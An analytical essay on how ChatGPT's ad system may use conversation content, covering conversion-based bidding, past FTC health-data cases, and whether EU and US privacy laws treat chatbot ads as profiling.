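Purchase reports can also improve the ads that other people see. In the campaigns that OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* describes, an advertiser chooses one goal, such as a sale or a booking, and says how much it would pay for it. OpenAI's system then predicts how likely each ad opportunity is to lead to that goal and bids accordingly. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, but for ads paid by the click, the usual one is

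bid per click = value of a conversion × predicted chance that a click leads to a conversion

Suppose the car dealer would pay up to $100 for a booked test drive, and the system has learned from 2,000 earlier clicks on car ads.

| Conversation before the click | Clicks | Bookings | Chance of a booking | Bid per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User mentions a deadline | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | $4 |
| User mentions no deadline | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | $1 |

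The user in the used-car thread has a baby due in six weeks, so the bid for the dealer's ad would be $4. The system could learn that deadlines matter, without anyone specifying it, by comparing conversations that led to bookings with those that didn't. The more purchases advertisers report, the finer the patterns it can find.

It isn't known which details of a conversation ChatGPT's ad system compares in this way. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, lists ad quality, relevance, and the likelihood of a click and a conversion, but not what goes into those estimates.

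A record of one person might show that they bought a child seat on 3 December, whereas a model like this contains only general patterns, such as the higher booking rate among people with deadlines. Nobody can look up a user in the model, and removing one person's purchase would hardly change it. So a user who deletes their ads data probably doesn't remove what the system has already learned from it.

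The system learns a general pattern from other people's purchases and also applies it to individuals. It can estimate how likely a new user is to book a test drive even if OpenAI has no earlier record of that user. The FTC staff's condition limits what a company can keep about someone, but even a strict no-retention rule for this user's data would not prevent the prediction.

Advertisers can also pay for each time an ad appears, and the system then counts some sales to people who saw the ad but never clicked. Because those people have no click reference, OpenAI has to either keep a record of who saw the ad and recognise the buyer in some other way, or estimate the number of purchases from general patterns. OpenAI says it uses such estimates for some conversions that it can't link to an ad.

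### GoodRx and BetterHelp

Ordinary conversion tracking has exposed people's health information before. GoodRx, a US company that offers discounts on prescription drugs, had promised users it would not share their health information with advertisers. According to an FTC complaint in 2023, trackers on its site sent Facebook, Google and others the names of drugs people had looked up. In August 2019, GoodRx also compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their contact details to Facebook and showed them ads about their conditions. GoodRx paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising, but admitted no wrongdoing.

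The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, shows why hashing didn't help. In 2017 and 2018, BetterHelp uploaded more than 7 million people's hashed email addresses to Facebook, which still matched more than 4 million of them to Facebook accounts. An address from BetterHelp suggested that its owner had sought therapy, even without any mention of mental health. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in 2023, also without admitting wrongdoing.

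OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) bar advertisers from sending data about health, financial distress, religion or other sensitive matters, and from using event or audience names that reveal them. Even so, the page addresses in Buchodi's traffic included one that named a medical condition, one from a site offering help with debts and one for a form about starting a lawsuit. The pixel removes the end of each address, where most labels are, but keeps the part that names the page. Pixels on ordinary shops rarely reveal anything this sensitive, but ChatGPT has many kinds of advertisers.

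Such a leak can be accidental. OpenAI recommends installing the pixel on relevant pages, but a developer may add it to the whole site and forget that one page is about an illness. In both FTC cases, the agency pursued the company that sent the data, not Facebook. OpenAI's terms likewise make advertisers responsible for what they send.

### Consent, hashing and totals

OpenAI's main answer is that people can choose whether to be tracked. It requires advertisers to tell visitors about the tracking and to get consent where the law demands it, and the pixel has a setting that blocks reports until a visitor agrees. Digiday's *OpenAI starts laying foundations for ChatGPT ads in EU* reports that OpenAI added consent controls as it prepared to sell ads in Europe, where companies generally need permission before they track someone. In the United States, companies can usually track people until they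 object, and the pixel assumes consent unless the advertiser changes the setting or the pixel finds an earlier refusal.

The pixel's consent setting blocks reports, but it takes effect only after the browser has requested the pixel's code from OpenAI and sent the __obi cookie with that request. *You installed OpenAI's tracker yourself* (Schipper, 2026) warns developers about this problem. Advertisers can avoid it by loading the code only after the visitor agrees. Consent banners often fail on chatbots' own websites too. Researchers at IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, found that 80.8% of outside services stayed active after the researchers rejected cookies, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026).

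OpenAI's reports to advertisers show only totals, and its contract also forbids advertisers to use them to identify anyone. But this doesn't limit what OpenAI learns from advertisers. Google and Meta have received the same kind of data for years. OpenAI may also have the conversation in which the buyer explained why they needed the product, which is new.

For now, OpenAI receives much less of this data than its tools allow. Many advertisers haven't turned on conversion tracking, partly because their lawyers won't accept OpenAI's terms, according to Digiday's *OpenAI's measurement gaps are keeping ChatGPT ads budgets at test level*. One US agency said this was true of almost all its clients. Accuracast, another agency, ran a British campaign that brought in completed forms, but two weeks later OpenAI's system still showed no conversions.

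## Whether privacy law counts these ads as profiling

With the personalisation setting off, ChatGPT's ad system may still use everything the user has written in the current thread. EU law probably treats this as profiling if the ad depends on the user's circumstances, but not if it depends only on the subject of the latest question. Whether the ads count as profiling matters little in most American states, because their laws exempt ads based on what people do in a company's own app. No regulator or court appears to have decided the question for any chatbot.

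### The European definition

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling in Article 4(4) as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include analysing or predicting someone's economic situation, health, interests or behaviour.

The definition mentions neither storage nor past behaviour, so it can give a different result from the FTC's 2009 test, which depended partly on what a company kept. Suppose a chatbot company infers from a conversation that the user will soon earn less, shows a loan ad and deletes everything a second later. It has still evaluated the user's economic situation. A search engine that matches an ad to the word "hotel" and stores the query for years fails the FTC's test, though it may not have evaluated anyone when it chose the ad.

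In guidelines from 2018, European privacy regulators split the definition of profiling into three parts. The processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate something about a person. ChatGPT's ads meet the first two parts, since software picks the ad using messages from someone's account, but whether they meet the third is disputed.

The companies can argue that their aim is to match ads to a topic. Zard, Goga and colleagues support this argument in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 3/2025*, although they want stricter rules for advertising. They accept that contextual ads may use some personal data, but place them outside profiling because the data isn't normally used to evaluate the individual. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, also recognised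 in draft guidelines that some advertising involves no profiling.

But Zard and colleagues had in mind ads matched to the setting they appear in, such as a YouTube video. An advertiser can place a health supplement beside a video called "Coping with depression" without handling any data about the viewers. Zard and colleagues call this contextual micro-targeting and warn that it reaches vulnerable people about as well as profiling does. In a chatbot, the setting is largely what the user has written about their own life, so the company can't match an ad to it without using personal data.

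OpenAI's own sales pitch also supports the critics' case. In *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), OpenAI tells advertisers that people can explain "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". What matters to someone is close to the GDPR's "personal preferences", and a constraint such as a tight budget is part of an "economic situation". According to the EDPB's draft, companies often profile users when they gather their preferences to show them matching ads.

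The answer may therefore differ from one ad to the next, even within the used-car thread.

| What the ad depends on | Example | Does this evaluate the user? |
|---|---|---|
| The subject of the latest question | An ad for cars in general | Probably not |
| A limit the user stated | An ad for cars under $12,000 | Arguable, since the system only applies what the user asked for |
| A need worked out from several facts | A loan ad, because the user's income will fall after the birth | Probably |
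| A prediction of what the user will do | A higher bid, because people with deadlines book more test drives | Probably, if the system makes the prediction about this user |

OpenAI hasn't published enough to show which rows describe its system. The last row is particularly uncertain. If the system uses a user's messages to estimate whether that user will book a test drive, there seems to be little difference between predicting how well an ad will do in that kind of conversation and predicting how the user will behave. OpenAI could still argue that it does only the first.

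The GDPR doesn't ban profiling, but it requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. A company that profiles people should also tell them so and explain the consequences, as the EDPB notes. Stricter rules apply only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Few ads have such effects, but the EDPB considers it a warning sign if an advertiser uses knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities. A loan ad aimed at someone about to lose income is closer to having a significant effect than an ad for a roomy car.

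### Sensitive facts in an ordinary thread

The GDPR's rules on special category data may cause OpenAI more trouble than the definition of profiling. Whether or not they are profiling anyone, companies may not use data on health, religion, politics or sexuality unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The list includes explicit consent but not a company's commercial interests.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In a 2022 case about publishing Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests online, it held that a spouse's name could count as sensitive data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that visits to certain websites could reveal sensitive facts, and that it made no difference whether the information was correct or whether the company was looking for it. In 2024 it ruled that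 an order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the customer may be buying it for someone else.

Under these rulings, the mention of the baby in the used-car thread very probably makes part of the thread health data. The pregnant person could be the user or the user's partner, but the 2024 ruling suggests that this uncertainty doesn't help the company. OpenAI's ad rules are narrower. They exclude conversations about a "sensitive health condition", and an ordinary pregnancy may not be one. The user's money worries get no special protection in EU law because financial data is not on the list.

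The Meta ruling also covers data that a company collects in one block. If the block contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate from the rest at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole block unless there is an exception. A thread of 40 messages could easily be such a block. OpenAI might answer that its system can separate the passages, or that it never uses the sensitive ones to choose an ad, but it would then have to show that this is true.

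A court might be reluctant to apply the rule this strictly. In 2019 the same court accepted that search engines can't check every link for sensitive data in advance, and required them to check only when someone asks for a link to be removed. It could give chatbot companies similar leeway. But search engines list pages that other people have published, whereas a chatbot company chooses to use its customers' messages for advertising.

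Regulators may need little information to treat advertising data as sensitive. On 2 October 2026, Norway's data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company owned by Microsoft, €8.6 million over ads in Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. According to Europrivacy (2026), Xandr had processed users' advertising IDs and IP addresses together with the fact that they were using Grindr, which the authority treated as data about sexual orientation. Xandr had relied on Grindr's consent form, which was invalid. The name of an app is about the simplest context an ad can have, but it became sensitive here because Xandr received it with identifiers that could single out the user.

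### OpenAI's legal basis for ads without consent

OpenAI's European privacy policy gives the user's consent as the legal basis for personalised ads. For what the policy calls "generic ads", which OpenAI matches to the current chat, the legal basis is the "legitimate interests" of OpenAI and others. The policy lists these interests as making AI accessible to everyone and helping advertisers reach people who might want their products.

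The policy came into effect in late August 2026, as ads reached the EU. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026), OpenAI had emailed European users on 15 August to say that ads would not be personalised at first and that it would ask them before changing this. So all the ads shown in the EU so far should be the kind that OpenAI shows without consent.

Meta's experience explains why OpenAI asks for consent to personalised ads. Meta first argued that behavioural ads were part of its contract with users, and regulators fined it €390 million in January 2023. It then claimed a legitimate interest, but that argument failed after the Court of Justice ruled against it that July. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* concludes that Meta turned to consent because it had run out of other options.

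None of those decisions concerned ads based only on a current conversation, so OpenAI's reliance on legitimate interests could still be valid. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the policy is the company's own account of its legal position and that no authority has assessed it. A company can rely on this basis only if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights do not outweigh it.

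The first condition is probably easy to meet, since selling ads is an ordinary business purpose. The second is harder, because OpenAI doesn't need the other 39 messages if an ad matched only to the latest question would work nearly as well. OpenAI may have data on how much the rest of the thread improves its ads, but it hasn't published any.

The third condition depends partly on what users reasonably expect. OpenAI told Europeans by email that it would use the current topic of the conversation, which is narrower than the policy's wording. A user who had read the email would probably expect a car ad in the used-car thread, but would be less likely to expect a loan ad based on something they had written about their job six days earlier.

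The GDPR also gives people an unconditional right to stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, and the EDPB's draft applies this right to targeted ads shown individually to a user. If "generic" ads count as direct marketing, a European could demand that OpenAI stop using the chat to choose ads, and OpenAI would have to comply without weighing its own interests. OpenAI's policy lists the right to object to direct marketing but doesn't specify whether that right covers these ads. Users could avoid the ads by choosing the ad-free version of the Free plan, but a regulator might not accept that people should have to give up messages and features to use an unconditional right.

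How the "generic" ads work also affects whether consent to personalised ads is valid. Consent has to be freely given, and a 2024 EDPB opinion on large platforms that ask users to consent or pay recommended a free alternative without behavioural ads. OpenAI seems to offer one, since people who refuse personalisation can keep using ChatGPT for free with ads based on the current chat. But if those ads also evaluate the user's circumstances, people who refuse personalisation are still profiled, though less.

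### Whether the Digital Services Act's ban reaches ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, goes further than the GDPR by banning some ads based on profiling. Some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban all such ads, according to DSA Observatory's *What does the DSA mean for online advertising and adtech?*, but the final law bans only those aimed at minors or based on sensitive data. The sensitive-data ban, in Article 26(3), covers ads "based on profiling" that uses special category data, and it uses the GDPR's definitions of both terms. According to the EDPB, this ban applies even when the user has consented.

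If the ban covered ChatGPT, it would matter a great deal whether contextual ads count as profiling. An ad for child seats chosen because the system inferred a pregnancy would be illegal if the inference counted as profiling, even if the user had consented. If the system had only matched the ad to the words "child seat" in the user's question, the ban probably wouldn't apply.

However, Article 26 applies to "providers of online platforms". The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, as Facebook does. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which is a separate category. A private conversation doesn't reach the public, so on a plain reading Article 26(3) doesn't cover ads in ordinary ChatGPT threads.

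*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) supports a wider reading by classifying ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform. It cites custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Even then, the ban might cover only ads shown with shared custom GPTs. The Commission has separated a service's functions in this way before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

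Even ChatGPT's designation as a search engine may not cover ordinary chat. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't decided.

From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of its advertising system and publish a searchable archive of its ads. The archive must show whether the advertiser aimed each ad at particular groups and, if so, the main criteria used. If context hints count as criteria, outsiders could see for the first time how often advertisers use them to describe people's circumstances.

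According to CDT's *Joint Statement against X's Sensitive Ads Targeting* (2025), campaign groups searched the ad archive kept by X, formerly Twitter, and found that major brands and public institutions had apparently targeted people by political opinion, religion, health or sexual orientation. The groups could invoke Article 26(3) because X is clearly an online platform. Someone who found the same thing in ChatGPT's archive would have to establish that the article applies to ChatGPT, or rely on the GDPR instead.

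Very large search engines must also offer a version of their recommendation systems that doesn't use profiling. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* notes that it isn't clear when a chatbot has a recommendation system. If the rule covered the choice of ads, OpenAI would presumably argue that its ads based on the current chat are the version without profiling, and the Commission would have to decide whether they qualify.

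### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the main tests come from the states. Most state privacy laws define profiling in nearly the same words as the GDPR but attach much weaker consequences to it. People can usually opt out of profiling only when a company uses it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as whether to grant a loan, and showing someone an ad for a loan doesn't decide whether they get one.

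State rules on advertising depend instead on where the data came from. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021, which many other states have copied, lets people opt out of "targeted advertising". It defines this as ads based on a person's activity over time and across websites that don't belong to the company. It then lists exemptions, two of which could cover ChatGPT:

- ads based on the context of a person's "current search query, visit to a website, or online application"
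- ads based on "activities within a controller's own websites or online applications", a controller being the company that decides how to use the data.

The first exemption fits a short thread well and a long one less well, but OpenAI hardly needs it because the second covers anything the user does in ChatGPT, however long ago. Under a law like Virginia's, even ads based on last year's chats are not targeted advertising. The personalisation setting doesn't change this, although in Europe it determines which of two legal bases applies. OpenAI would lose the second exemption only if it used data from elsewhere, such as purchases that advertisers report.

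Most of these laws require consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, and the advertising exemptions don't remove that requirement. Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 goes further. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning, and it lets individuals sue. A company generally needs consent to use such data for anything beyond the service the person asked for. If ChatGPT's ad system inferred a pregnancy from a thread about cars and used it to choose an ad, OpenAI would find that hard to defend under the Washington law, even though the ad was contextual and appeared in its own app.

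The closest legal term for a chatbot ad is California's "nonpersonalized advertising". The California Consumer Privacy Act defines this as ads based solely on personal information "derived from the consumer's current interaction with the business", excluding the person's precise location. An ad based on the user's baby, budget and working hours could therefore qualify as nonpersonalized, as long as the user mentioned all of them in the current interaction. The same ad could count as profiling under the GDPR's definition.

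The word "solely" creates some risk for OpenAI. An ad no longer rests only on the current interaction if the ad system uses ChatGPT replies that memory has shaped, or if the advertiser has uploaded a list that includes the user. California also sets a condition for companies that rely on this category to use personal information for a short-term purpose. They may not use the information to build a profile or to change what the person sees outside the current interaction. OpenAI would break that condition if it stored a topic from the thread and used it for an ad a month later.

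These details have limited effect for most users. Californians' main right over advertising is to opt out when companies sell their data or share it for ads based on activity across different businesses. Ads based only on ChatGPT conversations don't involve either. Californians can also tell a company to limit its use of sensitive data, but the company may still show them nonpersonalised ads. In an example from the state's regulations, a religious bookshop may use a customer's interest in its religious books to advertise other religious goods, provided it doesn't build a profile of the customer or reveal their beliefs to others. By analogy, OpenAI could show an ad for prams in a thread about pregnancy.

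### Whether a month-long thread is one interaction

California's law doesn't define "current interaction". A shop visit or a search has an obvious end, but a user can return to a ChatGPT thread after a month and carry on, so it's unclear when that interaction ends. The question also arises in less extreme cases, since the average thread among the heavy users Karnam and colleagues studied lasted more than half a day.

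OpenAI could argue that the whole thread is a single interaction. The user chose to continue it, can scroll up and read all of it, and expects ChatGPT to take the earlier messages into account. Someone who asks "Which of those two has the bigger trunk?" regards last week's list of cars as part of the same conversation. It would be odd if the chatbot could use the earlier messages to answer but the ad system had to treat them as part of a different interaction.

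The wording of the law favours a shorter period, though. It lists nonpersonalised advertising as an example of "short-term, transient use", a phrase that is hard to apply to a month. Website operators also commonly treat a visit as over after a period of inactivity. Google Analytics, for instance, starts a new session after 30 minutes without activity by default. On that measure, the used-car thread contains several interactions, and an ad that relies on a message from six days ago uses information from an earlier interaction.

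The shorter period also seems closer to the purpose of the exemption. If a thread counted as one interaction however long it lasted, a company could extend the exemption by encouraging people to keep everything in one thread. If a user discussed cars, a divorce and a job search in the same thread over a year, the company would have something much like a stored history, and all of it would count as part of the current interaction.

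California's privacy agency drafted rules that would have let people opt out of behavioural ads even when a company used only its own records, with an exception for nonpersonalised ads. Under those rules, OpenAI would have had to know where one interaction ended and the next began. The agency dropped the behavioural ad provisions in 2025 after strong objections from businesses.

### How well the law protects guesses

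So far, how well the law protects an inference about a person has depended heavily on what the inference is about. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law and ethics at Oxford, predicted this problem in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They argue that EU law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than the data people provide themselves.

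Wachter and Mittelstadt start their argument with two rulings of the Court of Justice. In a 2014 case about immigrants who wanted to see the legal analysis behind decisions on their residence permits, the court held that the facts about them were personal data but the analysis was not. In 2017 it took a broader view and accepted that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. But it also held that the candidate couldn't use the right to correct data to change wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt see this as part of a wider pattern in which people may be able to find out about an assessment but have little power under privacy law to challenge whether it is reasonable.

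They also find gaps in each of the GDPR's individual rights. People can correct inaccurate data, but it is hard to prove that a prediction about the future is inaccurate. The stricter rules on sensitive data cover only certain categories of data, and the rules on automated decisions cover only decisions with significant effects. Companies can also invoke trade secrets to avoid explaining how they reached a conclusion.

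Suppose the ad system infers from the used-car thread that the user will struggle with money next year, shows a loan ad and discards the inference. If the user later asks OpenAI for a copy of their data, the inference won't be in it. The inference concerns money, so it isn't special category data, and the ad probably isn't a significant decision. The user could object to further ads of this kind but would have no clear way to learn of the inference or dispute it.

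Since 2019, the law has changed mostly in the way Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted. The rulings on spouses' names, website visits and medicines all extended protection to sensitive facts that a company could infer. In a 2025 case about credit scores, the court strengthened people's right to an explanation of automated decisions. But these rulings mainly cover sensitive inferences and significant decisions, so the criticism still applies to ordinary guesses about income, family plans or shopping habits.

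California's law has a different weakness, because it explicitly counts inferences as personal information but only if a business draws them "to create a profile about a consumer". The state's attorney general interpreted this broadly in a 2022 opinion, concluding that people can ask a business for guesses it has generated internally about their characteristics. A guess used for one ad and then deleted is less certain to count. A company that keeps its inferences therefore owes people more information about those inferences than one that makes new ones each time.

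### What regulators and lawmakers have done

European regulators have had little time to act, since ChatGPT ads began in the EU only on 24 August 2026. Antena 3's *Ultimele zile fără reclame pe ChatGPT* (2026) reported shortly before the launch that neither regulators nor courts had fully tested advertising in chatbots. The Irish Data Protection Commission would lead on any GDPR complaint, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin.

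The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR on 17 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on Guidelines 3/2025*. The 2025 draft explains how the two laws fit together for advertising but doesn't decide whether matching an ad to a user's own conversation is profiling. In late August, Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, asked whether existing EU rules can prevent ads based on sensitive information that people share with AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine shortly afterwards.

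A future decision against OpenAI might be overturned on appeal. Italy's regulator fined the company €15 million in 2024 for GDPR violations unrelated to ads, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Evidence will also be hard to collect, because each ad appears in a private conversation. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, makes a similar point about harms from AI companions.

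A coalition of US state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI, and New York has subpoenaed its records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says it is cooperating. New York has no broad privacy law like Virginia's or California's, but attorneys general can use consumer protection laws against misleading promises. Under those laws, what OpenAI told users about its ads may matter more than whether the ads count as profiling.

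Before the ads began, Senator Ed Markey argued in a 22 January letter to OpenAI that the company must not use people's intimate conversations for advertising (Markey, 2026). He made no exception for the current conversation, so he rejected the distinction on which most of the legal tests depend.

The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model law for legislators to adopt, also addresses the use of chatbot conversations for advertising. The Consumer Federation of America released it with the support of dozens of other groups. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan, who works for an association of privacy professionals, lists questions the bill raises, including whether companies may use a chatbot's inferences for advertising and whether they may classify a user's personality or behaviour when the user hasn't asked them to.

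These questions concern what a company infers, which most state laws on advertising do not address. Zweifel-Keegan also warns that rules limited to users' messages and the chatbot's replies could miss hidden text that a chatbot app can produce and store while it works out an answer. An ad system's guess that the user will soon need a loan could be in neither the messages nor the replies. Dozens of state bills on chatbots deal with safety, but few had specific privacy rules when the model bill came out.

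## Where the line between the two kinds of ad could be drawn

OpenAI in effect draws the line at the current thread, so an ad that uses no other thread and no stored history counts as contextual, however much the user has written in this one. Some critics would draw the line closer to the latest message. Others, including people in the advertising industry, would stop relying on the distinction and look at what a company infers and how it uses the inference. Studies of what users expect lean towards a narrower definition of contextual ads than OpenAI's, but none seems to have compared the two definitions directly.

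### Keeping the line at the edge of the thread

The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), a US trade body for advertising technology companies, comes close to defending OpenAI's line. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, its privacy counsel, Jason Snyder, describes matching an ad to the general topic of a chat as familiar contextual placement. He is more concerned with whether the company turns what someone wrote into a lasting interest profile used across conversations or services. The NAI has a stake in this because its members Criteo, Kargo and Adobe all work with ChatGPT's ad system.

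Still, there are good reasons to put the line there. A stored profile can leak, a court can demand it, and the company can sell it or combine it with other data. AOL could publish Thelma Arnold's searches only because it had kept them. None of this can happen to a guess that a company makes for one ad and deletes at once. Users can also scroll up to see what an ad might draw on, and start afresh by opening a new thread. And outsiders can check whether a company follows the rule by mentioning a baby in one thread, asking about cars in another, and seeing whether ads for child seats appear in the second.

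In *Is So-Called Contextual Advertising the Cure to Surveillance-Based “Behavioral” Advertising?*, Katharina Kopp (2023), a privacy advocate at the Center for Digital Democracy, doubts that contextual ads are harmless just because they don't track anyone. Kopp points out that software can now detect the tone and feeling of a page as well as its subject, so advertisers can reach the right people by choosing the content those people will be reading. An ad for a weight-loss programme beside an article about dieting could hurt a teenager with an eating disorder as much as a behavioural ad would. Kopp also noticed that in chat groups, an ad beside someone's words is easy to associate with that person. In a chatbot conversation, the user writes half the content, often about themselves.

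Laura Edelson, a computer scientist and former chief technologist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, raised the same doubt with AdExchanger, asking when the blurring line becomes "a distinction without a difference". One could say it already has in the used-car thread, because a loan ad reaches the user at the same worrying moment whether the system learned about the shorter working week from this thread or from last month's.

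Defenders of the line can answer that it was only meant to prevent lasting profiles, and that other rules can deal with exploitation. Snyder, for example, proposes that companies should use the least specific signal that still makes an ad relevant, let advertising topics expire, and never turn sensitive conversations into lasting categories. This answer is reasonable, but an ad that depends on the baby, the working hours and the move together uses much more than a general topic, so Snyder's defence doesn't cover everything OpenAI's rules allow.

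### Judging the inference instead of the label

Konrad Shek, policy director at the Advertising Association, a British industry body, thinks regulators are wrong to treat contextual ads as good and personalised ads as bad. In *The wrong question in the online advertising privacy debate*, Shek notes that contextual ads can still involve IP addresses and rough locations, and that a typical ad auction mixes contextual and personal signals. Shek thinks regulators should instead ask which data a company collects, why, for how long, who else gets it and what control people have. Shek would reserve the strictest rules or bans for practices such as profiling children, or inferring people's health or sexuality and trading that information across sites without meaningful consent.

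For chatbots, this approach has the advantage of drawing the line according to harm. It would treat the loan ad the same way whichever thread the system had used. It could also allow an ad for tennis rackets based on a year-old chat about tennis, because that ad, though behavioural, is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Shek's view is not surprising, since advertisers would benefit if regulators stopped presuming against personalised ads. But a sharp critic of OpenAI also worries more about how conversations are used than about how the ads are categorised. Zoë Hitzig resigned from the company the week the ads began and explained why in a February 2026 essay, *Former OpenAI researcher quits as firm explores advertising like Facebook*. She doesn't consider ads unethical in themselves, but she fears that ads built on the "archive of human candor" ChatGPT's users have created could manipulate people in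 ways nobody yet understands.

Inferences are hard to judge because outsiders can't see them. ChatGPT's ad system may never record the sentence "this user will soon earn less". It may simply give the loan ad a higher score, which leaves a regulator with no written inference to review. Shek acknowledges a related objection that people have promised to regulate the practice before, and enforcement has been weak for years.

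Shek replies that the standards need to be sharper and easier to enforce. For enforcement, Hitzig suggests a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding power over which conversational data may be used for ads. She also suggests putting the data under the control of a trust or cooperative, like MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

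Regulators could also test the ads without seeing the inferences. They could run the used-car thread with and without the shorter working week and compare how many loan ads appear. At the ad rate SE Ranking found for commercial prompts, collecting 1,000 ads for each version would take about 8,000 conversations in total, which a regulator could easily run.

Deciding what to forbid is harder. Shek puts "first-party contextual signals" with clear retention limits at the low-risk end and inferring and trading health data at the high-risk end. If OpenAI inferred from a conversation about cars that a user was pregnant, used that inference for one ad and didn't trade it, the case would have features of both.

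### Moving the line closer to the latest message

A narrower definition would call an ad contextual only if it depends on just the latest message or a short stretch of conversation around it. The FTC staff's "single search query" is the obvious precedent. Kopp considers that 2009 definition outdated and wants regulators to write a new one, but doesn't propose how many messages it should cover.

This would keep chatbot ads close to the search ads that companies compare them with. The system couldn't combine a remark from Monday with one from Friday. It would also settle how much of a month-long thread counts as current, which California's law leaves unclear.

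But messages are a poor unit for drawing the line. "Which of those two has the bigger trunk?" is useless for choosing an ad without the messages before it, while someone who pastes in a medical letter and asks for a summary has put more personal information into one message than most people put into a whole thread. There's also no principled reason to set the limit at one message rather than three or five.

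The first problem has a fairly simple solution. The chatbot has to read the earlier messages anyway to answer the question, so it could restate the question as "compare trunk space in two used cars" and pass only that to the ad system. A rule could also exclude pasted and uploaded documents. Any limit on the number of messages would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the 30 minutes after which Google Analytics ends a visit.

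The restatement needs its own rules, since the chatbot could just as easily write "compare trunk space for a couple expecting a baby". A short window therefore can't replace limits on inference. The two would work better together, with the window determining which ads a company may call contextual and the limits on inference determining which it may show at all.

### Contextual integrity

Patients don't lose their privacy when a doctor sends their records to a specialist, but they would be shocked if the doctor sold the records to a marketing company. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) uses this example to explain contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flowing as people expect in the setting where they shared it.

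The theory describes a flow of information using five parameters. Three are people or organisations: the sender, the recipient and the subject (the person the information is about). The others are the type of information and the transmission principle, the condition under which it moves, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". If one parameter changes, an acceptable flow may become unacceptable. The table applies the five parameters to the user's remark that a baby is due.

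| Parameter | The user tells the assistant | The ad system picks an ad | The dealer saves the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user | OpenAI, as provider of the assistant | OpenAI, through the link |
| Recipient | OpenAI, as provider of the assistant | OpenAI, as seller of ads | The car dealer |
| Subject | The user's family | The user's family | The user's family |
| Type of information | A baby is due | A baby is due, or a need for a family car | This visitor is probably expecting |
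| Transmission principle | To get help choosing a car | To sell advertising | On a click, without the user noticing the label |

The last column clearly shows a new flow, since the dealer is a new recipient. The middle column is harder to classify because OpenAI is both sender and recipient. OpenAI could argue that no information has flowed, because the user's remark is still with the company that received it.

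Nissenbaum's work offers two answers. One is that a recipient is defined by the role it is playing, and that companies should keep information from different settings separate, even when they own all of it. The other is to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) credits this idea to her collaborator Anupam Datta and is "increasingly persuaded" by it.

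The next step is to find out what people expect in the setting. When a technology is new, Nissenbaum looks for an older activity with the same purpose. In 2011 she compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, and concluded that companies should keep search histories strictly confidential and perhaps delete them promptly, as many libraries do with their records.

An assistant is harder to compare, because its role can change within a conversation. Someone who asks about trunk space is talking to something like a car salesperson, and won't be surprised by an ad for a car. If they add that money will be tight after the birth, they are speaking more as they would to a friend or an adviser. On this view, the car ad fits the setting but the loan ad doesn't, even if the remark about money was in the latest message.

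The theory also applies to inferences. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, often made by companies, that if they may hold some data, they may use whatever they infer from it. Her example is Target, the American retailer that identified pregnant customers from their purchases. The customers may have accepted that the shop had a record of their toiletries and vitamins, but not that it knew about a pregnancy. Likewise, if an ad system infers a pregnancy from a conversation about cars, that inference should get the protection people expect for information about pregnancy, not for information about cars.

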